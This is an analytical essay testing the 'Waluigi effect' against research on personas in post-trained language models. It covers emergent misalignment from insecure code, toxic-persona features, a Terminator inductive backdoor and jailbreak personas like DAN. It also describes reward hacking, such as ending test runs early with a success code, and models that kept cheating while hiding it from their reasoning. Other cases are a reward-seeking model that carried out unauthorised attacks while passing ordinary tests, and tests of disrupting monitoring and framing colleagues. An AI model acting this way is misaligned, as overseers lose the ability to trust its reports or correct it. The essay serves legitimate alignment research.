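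The researchers also compared the stages of post-training, which is unusually close to the comparison needed to test Nardo's claim. The evil vector had a larger effect after fine-tuning on example answers than it had on the base model. This effect shrank after direct preference optimisation and changed little in the final stage, outcome-based reinforcement learning. If the initial rise was real, learning to be an assistant made the model easier to push towards evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues doubt that it was, and suggest that traits are simply easier to extract from models that follow instructions. The chatbots also answered in a chat format that the base model doesn't have, which could account for some of the difference. The later fall fits poorly with Nardo's view either way, because she thought preference training was the part of post-training most likely to make things worse.

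Unlike steering, prompting with ordinary text doesn't require access to the network. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven pairs of small open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They described a person to the model, changed one of 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much this changed the log odds between two possible answers. The average effect after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model. At the top of that range, a change that multiplied the odds of an answer by 1.65 in the base model would multiply them by about 12 after post-training.

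Part of that increase may be the loss of variety seen in other studies, since a model that has become more confident in all its answers will have larger log odds throughout. But the change was uneven. In OLMo 3, fine-tuning strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in every task. The results are hard to reconcile with a single character who answers the same way whoever he is supposed to be. They provide little evidence about waluigis, because the attributes were things like age, attitudes and habits, and did not include being the trained character's moral opposite.

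### What insecure code brought out

Researchers can also look for other characters by training a chatbot on a small amount of bad behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and advocated enslaving humans.

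The persona selection model explains this as an inference about who writes such code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with three guesses about the Assistant:

| The Assistant is | Before | Chance of writing flawed code unasked | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 98% | 1% | 57% | 3% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 30% | 26% | 42% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 60% | 17% | 55% |

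A malicious Assistant also has opinions about humanity, so the model picks up those opinions along with the code. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, and the weights would barely have changed. This matches the results of inoculation prompting, which can keep a model trained on bad code from becoming broadly hostile. Bad code alone would not easily explain those results, because the code is the same with or without the request.

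The table shouldn't be taken too literally. After thousands of examples, strict updating would leave no weight on the honest Assistant, yet in a later replication on four open models, only 17 to 35 per cent of answers were misaligned. Either training shifts weight between characters far less than the rule implies, or a malicious character doesn't show his malice in most of his answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, which produced 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most in misaligned versions of the model, steered with each one, and kept the ten that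 controlled misalignment best.

The strongest feature responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. A reward is a single number with no text to copy, so the model must have got these personas elsewhere, most plausibly from its earlier training.

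The Assistant survives this treatment as well. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the misalignment score of the insecure-code model down to 0.1 per cent. (As the work on conditional misalignment showed, a score like that can hide trouble in other contexts.)

These experiments are strong evidence that a villain character, or parts of one, survives in the network. Wang's team also repeated the work on "helpful-only" versions of the models, which OpenAI had trained to answer questions but not to refuse harmful ones. If safety training made the villain easier to elicit, the safety-trained versions should have become misaligned more easily. However, fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned both versions of GPT-4o to a similar degree, and reinforcement learning misaligned the helpful-only o3-mini considerably more than the safety-trained one.

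This is evidence against Nardo, but it isn't a clean test. The helpful-only models had also learned to be assistants, so they may have had a waluigi of their own. The helpful-only GPT-4o already gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time. The experiment also measured how much a given amount of further training changes a model, whereas Nardo's claim is mainly about what a user can bring out with a prompt, which may need a different measure.

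Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) replicated the finding on open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful fine-tuning had produced. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. The team then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found many descriptions of villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

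Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. In the most successful attempt, 4.6 per cent of answers were misaligned and 32 per cent were incoherent. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same pages produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers and far fewer incoherent ones. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the role of assistant. If so, a model would learn much more about the Assistant from a villainous reply to a user than from a page about a villain. They can't yet rule out a more mundane explanation, that models learn more easily from text written by another model.

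### The good Terminator in 1984

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues ran the experiment that looks most like Nardo's prediction. They trained a model to answer like the protective Terminator of *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out and is mainly set, it behaved like that film's killer Terminator. Training on benevolent behaviour had produced malevolent behaviour in a context that the training never covered.

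The other character clearly survived, since no training example described him. The model must have inferred which character it was being trained to play and used what it had already learned about him in 1984. There is also a good case that training made him easier to elicit. Telling an ordinary chatbot that it is 1984 should not make it express a wish to kill anyone. After the training, the date was enough because the training had already supplied the rest of the description, as in Nardo's argument for why such characters become easier to elicit.

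But the villain came from the films, and the model didn't have to derive him by reversing the hero's traits. The films have two Terminators, and the date indicates which one is meant. Nardo would have much better evidence if a model trained to answer like Mary Poppins turned cruel when someone changed the year. The Assistant lies somewhere between these cases. No earlier film shows him as a killer, but fiction is full of murderous computers, which is why Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. The experiment also doesn't show that training made the killer easier to elicit in general, since anyone could presumably have elicited him beforehand by asking for the Terminator of the first film.

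*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the Waluigi effect an empirical phenomenon but contributes a formal model. It treats a language model's output as a combination of distributions, one for each persona, and works out how constraining the combination must change its components. This can show how the effect might arise, but testing whether it does would require eliciting the same opposite persona from the same language model before and after training. The stage-by-stage steering of OLMo 3 is the only one of these experiments that comes close.

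### Whole characters or loose parts?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models contain characters. They could say instead that a network has directions for traits such as sarcasm, cruelty and formality, which training strengthens or weakens. The word "persona" is vague enough to allow this reading. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use it for any disposition in a model's behaviour and say that nobody has defined it precisely.

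Much of the detail supports the sceptic. Only one of the ten features that Wang's team found seemed to represent a consistent kind of villain. Most of the others related to sarcasm, fiction, understatement or scathing reviews. Different features led to different kinds of bad behaviour, and no single feature quite predicted how any of the misaligned models behaved. In Vetter's models, some of the most effective features had labels like "propagandistic praise" and "prescriptive gender morality", which sound more like tones of voice than characters. In the work on the Assistant Axis, the directions that separate roles accounted for only a fifth to a third of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, although the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

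The evidence may also make post-trained models look more like their base models than they are. Marks and colleagues point out that features left over from pretraining could be easier to interpret than features that post-training created. Some features do appear only after post-training, and they often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions. In one study, features that appeared only after post-training made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

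The case for whole characters rests on traits linked only by the sort of person who has them. Betley's group also trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and the model then claimed that the United States had 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. A sceptic can explain this with a single direction for nineteenth-century text. The Terminator result is harder to explain this way, because the model had to connect a date, a film and a change of allegiance. One could describe that as a set of directions with a rule for when each applies, but that description includes everything "character" was supposed to mean.

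The choice between the two readings hardly matters for Nardo's basic claim, since loose directions would be enough to make an opposite trait easy to elicit. Only her explanations from rules and plots require the model to infer what kind of person is speaking, and the effect of asking for insecure code is the best sign that post-trained models still do this.

If the sceptic is right, the idea of a disguised waluigi suffers most, because nobody is hiding behind the Assistant's polite answers and the network merely contains directions that could produce rude ones. Features might help test this, because a villain with real weight might leave traces while the model was still behaving well. Wang and colleagues found something similar. When only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, GPT-4o still scored zero on their misalignment questions, but the toxic persona feature was already more active.

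## Does heavier reinforcement learning make characters the wrong description?

The dispute in 2023 was mostly about chatbots that had gone through fairly light RLHF. Developers now add long outcome-based training, in which models solve coding problems or carry out agent tasks, which take many steps with software tools. Much of the evidence that characters survive post-training comes from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which predate this training's present scale. A critic can accept that evidence and still argue that characters are the wrong way to describe newer models.

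### What a passing test rewards

RLHF rewards text that people like, so the character a reply seems to come from affects its reward. A patient explanation will usually score better than a surly one with the same facts. In outcome-based training, code that passes the tests earns the same reward whether it seems to come from a cheerful assistant or a bored contractor.

Heavier reinforcement learning doesn't by itself erase the Assistant. With a KL penalty, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses that earn equal rewards ideally stays the same, so a model that began as a polite assistant should stay one. But developers can set the penalty to zero, which removes that guarantee. Rewards can also favour habits that hardly anyone in the pretraining text had.

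Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one episode in a million a model checks how its work will be scored before each step, and that this habit raises its chance of getting through a step from 95 to 99 per cent. On a ten-step task, the habit raises the success rate from about 60 to 90 per cent, so keeping only the successful episodes multiplies the odds of the habit by 1.5. On a hundred-step task, the success rate rises from 0.6 to 37 per cent, and the same selection multiplies the odds by 62. If the habit carries over from each task to the next, and each round of training reproduces it at its rate among the successful episodes, most episodes will show the habit after 34 of the short tasks or 4 of the long ones. Long agent tasks can turn a small advantage into a large change in behaviour, whether or not any author ever wrote that way.

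However, training can reward a habit only after the model shows it, which could take a long time if the habit appears in one episode in a million. What the model learned in pretraining still determines which habits have a chance of being rewarded.

Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no character behind it. For example, networks that started from random numbers and never saw a human game have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. But a language model can already write as people who pursue goals, so reinforcement learning may adapt that ability instead of building a new one.

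Researchers don't yet understand well how much post-training adds. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. But both studies are about skills, and a character can learn a new skill without changing in other ways. For the objection to hold, training would have to give the model new aims.

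### Whose goals are they?

Marks and colleagues ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant would ever be surprised by what the chatbot did. They describe a range of answers. At one end, the "operating system" view holds that the network only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters in it. At the other end, the "shoggoth" view, named after the monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, holds that the network has alien goals of its own, plays the Assistant for its own reasons, and could drop the act.

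They place a "router" between these. This is a simple mechanism that post-training adds for choosing which character to write. For example, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems to be losing interest. The chatbot as a whole would then pursue engagement, though none of its characters wanted it.

A router could also deceive people without any character telling a lie. In another of their examples, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, when the Olympics come up. A researcher who looked for signs of lying inside the network might catch Alice lying but miss the switch to Bob.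 One commenter under the post proposed testing this by building a detector from cases in which the Assistant lies and seeing whether it also picks up deception by a router.

Marks and colleagues lean towards expecting characters to explain most of what a chatbot does. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might, and a model that can already write such people can easily fit that data by reusing that ability. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also report that the account seemed to predict behaviour no worse during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and they already found the account useful. They think characters could explain less if developers train models on tasks that no human-like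 character would fit, such as running hundreds of factories at once from sensor data.

Some critics think reinforcement learning has already turned heavily trained models into agents that use a simulator, much as a chess player uses a mental picture of the board. They point to a 2025 OpenAI experiment on models that cheated on coding tasks and wrote openly about it in their reasoning. When the researchers penalised the models for writing about cheating, the models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The critics find this easy to explain as the pursuit of reward but hard to explain as the simulation of a character, since they think few characters in the training text behave this way.

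I don't think the last step of that argument works, because people who are punished for admitting something often learn to keep quiet about it, and so do many characters in novels. The result shows that training pressure can separately change what a model does and what it writes about what it does. It doesn't show whether the model came to behave this way by simulating a character.

Other commentators deny that we have to choose between describing a model as a simulator and describing it as an agent. A commenter on *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a LessWrong post about these descriptions, argues that people pursue goals, so a good simulator of people will too. Instruction training makes the model more likely to simulate one kind of person, but the commenter thought it was still easy to prompt it into simulating others. That may be right about the model's starting point, but it leaves open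 what happens when rewards push the model to pursue goals further than any person would.

A third group expects training to change the Assistant itself. One critic of the persona selection model described how this might happen. The language model first learns to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Long training on difficult tasks then gradually changes the meaning of those words, so that a convenient phrase no longer counts as dishonest. The model at first gathers information and impresses people in order to help, but eventually does both for their own sake. In this scenario, no second agent appears behind the Assistant, but the Assistant itself changes until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text.

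These positions affect Nardo's argument differently. Her argument requires a character whose traits have recognisable opposites. If a model's goals belong to a router, the model could start behaving badly by changing character, even if the earlier character wasn't pretending to be good. If training has distorted the Assistant character, the opposite of the distorted character may not be the rude and deceitful one she had in mind.

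Her case could also fail even if characters explain everything. Another commentator thought that enough reinforcement learning would either build an agent from pieces of many characters or let one character absorb the rest. In the second case, the Assistant would account for all the model's behaviour, but no mixture of characters would remain to collapse into a waluigi.

The possibility closest to her croissant story is what Marks and colleagues call narrative agency. The Assistant may be sincere and have no plan to turn bad, while the network is writing a story in which he does, as the decent chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad* becomes a drug lord. Examining the Assistant's psychology would reveal nothing wrong, because the danger is in the plot. Outcome-based training seems likely to weaken the expectation of such a turn in the kinds of tasks it covers, since a model that produces a plot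 twist in the middle of a coding task usually loses its reward. It has less effect on conversations unlike any in the training.

### Cheating that spread

The best evidence that characters still matter under outcome-based training comes from reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might instead end the test run early with an exit code that signals success, before any test can fail.

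In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The models that learned to cheat then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, even though the models kept cheating.

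If the model is working out what sort of person the Assistant is, that would explain both why it behaves worse where there is no reward to gain and why permission to cheat makes a difference. Cheating with permission, like writing insecure code on request, is weak evidence of bad character. A model that only pursued reward would have no obvious reason to behave worse where no reward was available, and permission should make little difference to it, because the tricks earn the same reward either way. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, also explains the findings as inference about the Assistant's character and takes the effect of permission as the main clue.

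Another possible explanation of the permission effect is that the misbehaviour survived but may appear only when a prompt resembles the one that allowed the cheating, as in the experiments in *Conditional misalignment*. This doesn't refute the character account, since a character can also behave differently in different settings, but it makes a clean test score after such training less reassuring.

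Researchers outside Anthropic have found the spread harder to reproduce. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming contest problems with three loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they left the loopholes out of the prompt and instead fine-tuned the models beforehand on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing them.

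All four models learned to cheat in the first version, at most settings of the KL penalty. In the second, both OLMo models learned to cheat and both of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models failed to. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The researchers averaged the rate of misaligned answers over six tests, and the highest average among the second version's models was 12.8 per cent, for a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Its results on four of the tests were very uneven:

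| Test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| General questions from the original work on emergent misalignment | 2.5% |
| Questions about alignment | 5.5% |
| Chance to disrupt monitoring | 4% |
| Chance to frame a colleague | 65% |

The last test accounts for about five-sixths of the average. If learning to cheat had turned the Assistant into an all-round villain, we would expect the rates on the other tests to be higher. The same model also misbehaved slightly more after the researchers trained it the same way with the loopholes closed, so cheating may not explain the whole rise.

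Some other results don't fit well with the simplest character account. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the two versions, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat, but its misalignment score fell. They also varied the instructions for the smaller OLMo model, in some runs permitting the cheating or asking for it. The highest rates on the monitoring and colleague tests came with prompts like these, roughly the reverse of what Anthropic had found. They describe the result as unclear, and it comes from one model with one run per prompt, so I don't put much weight on it.

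On the other hand, two of the models became more misaligned after reading the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning. The documents contained no dialogues to copy. If facts about cheats affect a model's idea of the Assistant, it is easier to explain why a model that learns about cheating then behaves worse elsewhere.

The replication also suggests why cheating may sometimes fail to spread. In some runs, the model reasoned honestly towards a solution in writing, then cheated in its answer. Golechha and colleagues saw more of this when they raised the KL penalty, though they compared only two runs. They suspect that the model had memorised the trick and no longer needed to think about it. The penalty might encourage this because it grows as the text changes, and a model can keep its honest reasoning and change only a few lines at the end. A memorised trick would be weak evidence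 about the Assistant's character, so less would carry over to other situations.

### When the aim is the score

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model with extensive reinforcement learning on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments, chosen because they were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the trained model was willing to do serious harm to earn a high score, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy whatever was grading it. It also carried out unauthorised attacks, which the model never did before this training. One of the tests was based on the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents of this kind.

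A desire to satisfy the grader doesn't rule out a character, even though it looks like the pursuit of a task. Rogue AIs in fiction seldom have this motive and instead want power, revenge or paperclips, but a person sitting an important exam may care about little except satisfying the examiner.

The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond its current task. They also found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong.

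The harm here is more severe than in the earlier Anthropic study but more closely tied to reward. Marks and colleagues expected this of a router, whose goal should be easy to predict from the training and may not apply in unfamiliar settings. A character could also explain it, since pretraining text describes at length many people who are ruthless competitors but kind neighbours. Allowing the cheating during training should have different effects under the two explanations. It should prevent much of the harm if the model has inferred that the Assistant is ruthless, but a drive for reward that belongs to no character should develop either way.

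Long training may favour ruthlessness over malice. A villain who enjoys causing harm and an Assistant who only wants points will both exploit a loophole. But most tasks also offer chances to do harm that earns no points, and a villain who takes them will sometimes lose the reward. If he loses it on one task in a hundred because of his malice, strict updating halves his odds relative to the points-seeker every 69 tasks. A villain disguised well enough to lose no rewards would escape this pressure, as he would under RLHF.

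The model that Qi and colleagues produced resembles a disguised waluigi because it passes ordinary tests and misbehaves when a grader appears. But a disguised waluigi survives because his bad behaviour never comes up in training, whereas this model cheated throughout its training and earned rewards for it. It also takes one of the Assistant's aims too far instead of reversing it. Developers wanted the Assistant to do well on tasks, and the training made that matter more than everything else they wanted.

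## Is the effect stated precisely enough to test?

Nardo's definition isn't precise enough to classify the model that Qi and colleagues trained. A believer in the Waluigi effect could count the model's hidden ruthlessness as confirmation, and a sceptic could reply that the training hadn't reversed anything. Nardo doesn't say how to identify the "exact opposite" of a property, or what baseline to use when judging how easily that opposite can be elicited.

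Some readers questioned the precision of *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* as soon as it appeared. One admirer wished that phrases such as "the waluigi eigen-simulacra are attractor states of the LLM" rested on a theory with precise, testable predictions. Nardo replied in the comments that she had considered leaving out the technical terms, since they suggest a rigour that isn't there, but had kept them in the hope that people would interpret them loosely. But people can go on defending a loosely interpreted claim after results that should have refuted it.

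### Easier than what?

Suppose a model answers a certain question with hostility 5 per cent of the time, and training cuts this to 0.01 per cent. The number of bits needed to elicit a hostile answer, −log₂ of its probability, rises from 4.3 to 13.3. On the absolute reading, which is the natural way to take Nardo's definition, "easier" means easier than before the training. The number of bits should then have fallen, so the claim is false in this example.

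Quintin Pope objected to the Waluigi effect because he thought OpenAI had made mean behaviour harder, though not impossible, to elicit from ChatGPT, and that people therefore found it more remarkable when it happened. People have little reason to screenshot a rude reply from a base model. They could therefore share more screenshots of ChatGPT being rude even if training had made it rude less often.

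On the relative reading, the opposite only has to become cheaper than some unrelated behaviour that was equally rare at the start. Take a second behaviour that also began at 5 per cent, such as answering in riddles. Training will probably make it rarer too, and the relative reading depends on how much:

| | Before training | After training | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answer | 5% (4.3 bits) | 0.01% (13.3 bits) | 9.0 bits |
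| Riddles, first case | 5% (4.3 bits) | 0.001% (16.6 bits) | 12.3 bits |
| Riddles, second case | 5% (4.3 bits) | 0.1% (10.0 bits) | 5.6 bits |

In the first case, hostility has become ten times as likely as riddles, so the relative reading holds even though hostility is 500 times rarer than before. In the second case, both readings fail. The relative reading is a real claim about what training does to a network, but it is much less alarming than the absolute one, because it can hold when training has made hostility much rarer, as long as riddles have become rarer still.

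The starting point also matters. One commenter proposed comparing an RLHF model with "raw GPT", and Nardo said she would love to see evidence from outside Bing. But a base model goes through several stages of training to become a finished chatbot, and those stages may not all have the same effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that OLMo 3 became easier to steer towards evil at one stage of post-training and harder at the next, so researchers could report a rise or a fall from the same model depending on which two stages they compared.

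A reader who wrote a follow-up in September 2023 noticed another gap. Nardo's inequality about the cost of specifying a waluigi ignores the effort of jailbreaking the luigi first. The cost of a hostile answer is really the cost of getting the model out of its usual character plus the cost of hostility once it is out. Suppose that half of the untrained model's answers are out of character for an assistant and a tenth of those are hostile, which gives the 5 per cent above. After training, only 0.05 per cent are out of character, but a fifth of those are hostile, which gives 0.01 per cent. In bits:

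| | Leaving the usual character | Turning hostile once out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| After training | 11.0 | 2.3 | 13.3 |

Hostility is now twice as common among conversations that go wrong, but far rarer overall. Somebody who studies only failed conversations will therefore report a Waluigi effect that somebody who counts all conversations will deny. I suspect a good part of the disagreement in 2023 came from this difference.

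### Which opposite?

Reversing every trait in Nardo's sketch of ChatGPT gives a character who is rude, conservative, racist, deceitful and stupid. Her own jailbreak produced a different character, Chad McCool, who had to be clever enough to explain how to hot-wire a car. Another reader similarly argued that DAN, the jailbreak character Nardo called "the perfect waluigi", is still friendly and informative, and differs from ChatGPT mainly in having fewer filters.

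In practice, then, a waluigi reverses some of the traits and keeps others. With five traits, there are 31 ways to reverse at least one. Suppose an experimenter looks at the results for all 31 before choosing which one counts as the opposite. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of seeming to become more common by luck, the chance that at least one will do so is about 80 per cent.

The September follow-up argued that many characters have several reasonable opposites. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist, and the opposite of a therapist might be a client or someone who covertly damages people's mental health. Some properties have no opposite at all. For a chatbot that answers every question with the word "plant", the follow-up's best suggestion was a chatbot that doesn't. It therefore recommended replacing "exact opposite" with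 "intuitive opposite", which is an improvement provided that people agree on which opposite is intuitive before the experiment.

The same writer separated how likely a model is to write as the waluigi from how well it does so. Training for kindness might make cruelty more likely but leave it clumsy, or make it rarer and more skilful. Under Nardo's plot argument, better heroes would tend to come with more evil villains, so the writer scored some stories out of ten for good and evil. *The Lord of the Rings* got ten for both, but *Game of Thrones* got two for good and eight for evil, and many children's stories got seven for good and one for evil. These scores are one reader's impressions, and they give no clear reason to expect good and evil to rise together.

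The follow-up also predicted that a little training on a simple trait, such as kindness, should not make the opposite any easier to elicit, because the model has already learned what "unkind" means from its training text. The effect should appear only for characters that take a lot of work to specify. Chad McCool, for instance, should be easier to elicit from ChatGPT than from text-davinci-003. That comparison would not isolate the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI had used it on both models, but an experiment could check whether such a threshold exists.

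### Can a polite answer count against it?

Nardo suggested that when Chad McCool refused a second forbidden request, he might have been a waluigi back in disguise. If any polite answer can come from a waluigi in disguise, no amount of good behaviour will be evidence that the character isn't one.

Probability theory limits this defence. Suppose the waluigi would answer the forbidden request 60 per cent of the time and the luigi 1 per cent. An answer would then multiply the waluigi's odds by 60, and a refusal would multiply them by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. A refusal leaves the odds unchanged only if both characters refuse equally often, in which case an answer wouldn't be evidence for a waluigi either. Nardo treated her jailbreak's success as good evidence for her theory, so she must accept that the later refusals are at least weak evidence against it.

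In a later comment, she suggested that training had eliminated the waluigis that reveal themselves at random, leaving only thoroughly deceptive ones, each triggered by a different phrase. This version is easy to confirm by finding such a phrase, but very hard to refute. If testers try 10,000 phrases at random and none works, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 phrases of that kind would work. There could still be one among the quadrillion five-word phrases that can be made from a list of a thousand words.

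But such a waluigi would be hard to elicit. Picking one phrase out of a quadrillion takes about 50 bits, far more than the 13 bits it took to get a hostile answer in the earlier example. A better-disguised waluigi is harder to elicit, unless an attacker can guess the trigger. Nardo's claim that training doesn't remove disguised waluigis is therefore less compatible than it first appears with her claim that training makes opposites easier to elicit, and evidence that a perfectly hidden waluigi exists wouldn't show that users can find him.

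### Dividing a model into characters

The deepest version of this objection may be Nardo's own. In a comment under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, she wrote that a language model can be split into characters in more than one way, which she thought left the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". She planned a chapter on the problem and hoped to solve it by comparing it with a similar one in quantum mechanics, where a physical state can be written as a sum of other states in many ways.

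A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model is 80 per cent luigi (L) and 20 per cent waluigi (W). Now define two new characters by mixing them:

A = 0.9 L + 0.1 W

B = 0.4 L + 0.6 W

Suppose A is 90 per cent luigi and 10 per cent waluigi, while B is 40 per cent luigi and 60 per cent waluigi. A model that is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B gives the luigi a total of 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80 and the waluigi 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. This is the same model as one described as 80 per cent luigi and 20 per cent waluigi, because every possible conversation has the same probability under both descriptions. But the description using A and B contains no reliably good character, only one who is usually good and another who usually isn't. No amount of conversation with the model could show which description is right.

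This weakens some of Nardo's claims more than others. The claim that RLHF leaves 6 per cent of the weight on a disguised waluigi has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to divide up the model. Researchers may be able to find a division by looking inside the network, as Lu and colleagues did when they located the Assistant among other roles, but nobody has shown that theirs is the only sensible one. The basic claim doesn't need a division, because it is about whether hostile answers have become more or less probable in the model's text, and that is the same under both descriptions of the model.

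### How many bits does evil take?

Nardo's argument that the opposite takes little extra description has a similar weakness, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Pope suggested counting tokens, since those are what a user gives a language model. He compared three prompts based on *Star Trek*. The one for Captain Picard took four tokens, two for his name and two to show that this was a conversation. "Evil Captain Picard" took five. By Pope's count, the evil part is a fifth of the description, or a third without the two conversational tokens, so it is not negligible. His third prompt, which involved a Romulan infiltrator, took 17 tokens, and he thought that arguably more of them specified the character's sign than his traits.

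The infiltrator is the most interesting example because Nardo would call an enemy agent who passes as a loyal officer a disguised waluigi. Making Picard openly evil takes one extra token, but describing someone who seems loyal and isn't takes much more text. Token counts are a crude measure, since a common word and a rare one can both take a single token. Even so, they suggest that the argument that reversing a character's values takes little extra text works best for open villains, the ones training can catch.

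Another commenter called Kolmogorov complexity "basically a fake framework" in this context. Nardo answered that her preferred measure, the improbability of a character under the model's own prior, should agree with it up to a constant, because storytelling can express any computation. She admitted that the constant might spoil the explanation, though she thought this unlikely. It could easily do so, because results of this kind allow two measures to differ by a fixed amount that may be hundreds of bits, while Nardo's argument is about the handful of bits needed to reverse a few signs.

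### A theorem about prompts

Yotam Wolf and colleagues made the worry about hidden behaviour more exact in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). Within a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds, they prove that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. They conclude that training which weakens an unwanted behaviour without eliminating it isn't safe against adversarial prompts. They also point to jailbreaks that make ChatGPT adopt a malicious persona as a large-scale demonstration.

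The simulator picture gives a simple version of the argument. Let the model be a mixture in which a badly behaved component has weight α, and let each line that the user adds be, on average, b bits more probable in text by that component than in text by the rest. After n lines, the odds of the bad component are

α / (1 − α) × 2^(b·n)

so it takes about log₂[(1 − α)/α] / b lines to make it as likely as not. With b at 2 bits per line, a component that starts at 5 per cent needs three lines, and one that starts at 0.01 per cent needs seven.

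This version assumes that the user can keep writing lines that add evidence for the bad component, and that the trained model still treats those lines as evidence about who is speaking. Safety training may weaken the model's response to them. If it cut b to 0.1 bits per line, the user would need 133 lines, and if it cut b to zero, no prompt of this kind would work.

Even if both assumptions hold, the argument supports only part of Nardo's position, that RLHF doesn't make a model safe because attackers can write long prompts. It doesn't show that training makes the unwanted behaviour easier to elicit, and in the example the attacker needs more than twice as many lines after training. It also has nothing to do with opposites, since the calculation is the same if the bad component is replaced with a pirate. The condition that a behaviour must have some chance of occurring rules out very little,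 because a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. The length of the prompt needed is what matters in practice, and the theorem doesn't support the absolute reading on that point.

### False equations and a reversal

A few weeks after Nardo's post, the blogger Robert_AIZI tested one of its assumptions on GPT-4. If a model infers what kind of text it is reading, a run of false statements should lead it to produce more of them. In *Early Results: Do LLMs complete false equations with false equations?* (2023), he gave GPT-4 prompts containing up to 1,024 false sums, such as "1+3=18", followed by an unfinished one. He ran 100 prompts at each length.

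Wrong answers became more common as the number of false sums rose from 0 to 32, then less common up to 128, then more common again. The write-up also lists 128 as one of the two peaks, which contradicts this. Wrong answers never exceeded 38 in 100. Robert_AIZI called this mixed evidence for the simulator picture, because 32 false sums in a row ought to be overwhelming evidence that the next one will be false too.

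The shortfall is large. A model that treated the answers as random would still be right by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so it should have been wrong about 93 per cent of the time. However, the experiment used a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling and so favours the right answer. If the model gave the right answer 30 per cent and spread the other 70 per cent evenly over ten wrong ones, it would be wrong only 35 per cent of the time at that temperature. The low peak may therefore greatly understate the probability the model gave to wrong answers.

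GPT-4 was also a post-trained chatbot, and some of its answers read like an assistant's. After two false sums, eight of the 100 replies began a remark such as "This sequence does not follow" before the five-token limit cut them off. A base model would be less likely to comment on the list. So the experiment didn't separate whether the model inferred that the text was false from whether it would continue with more false sums.

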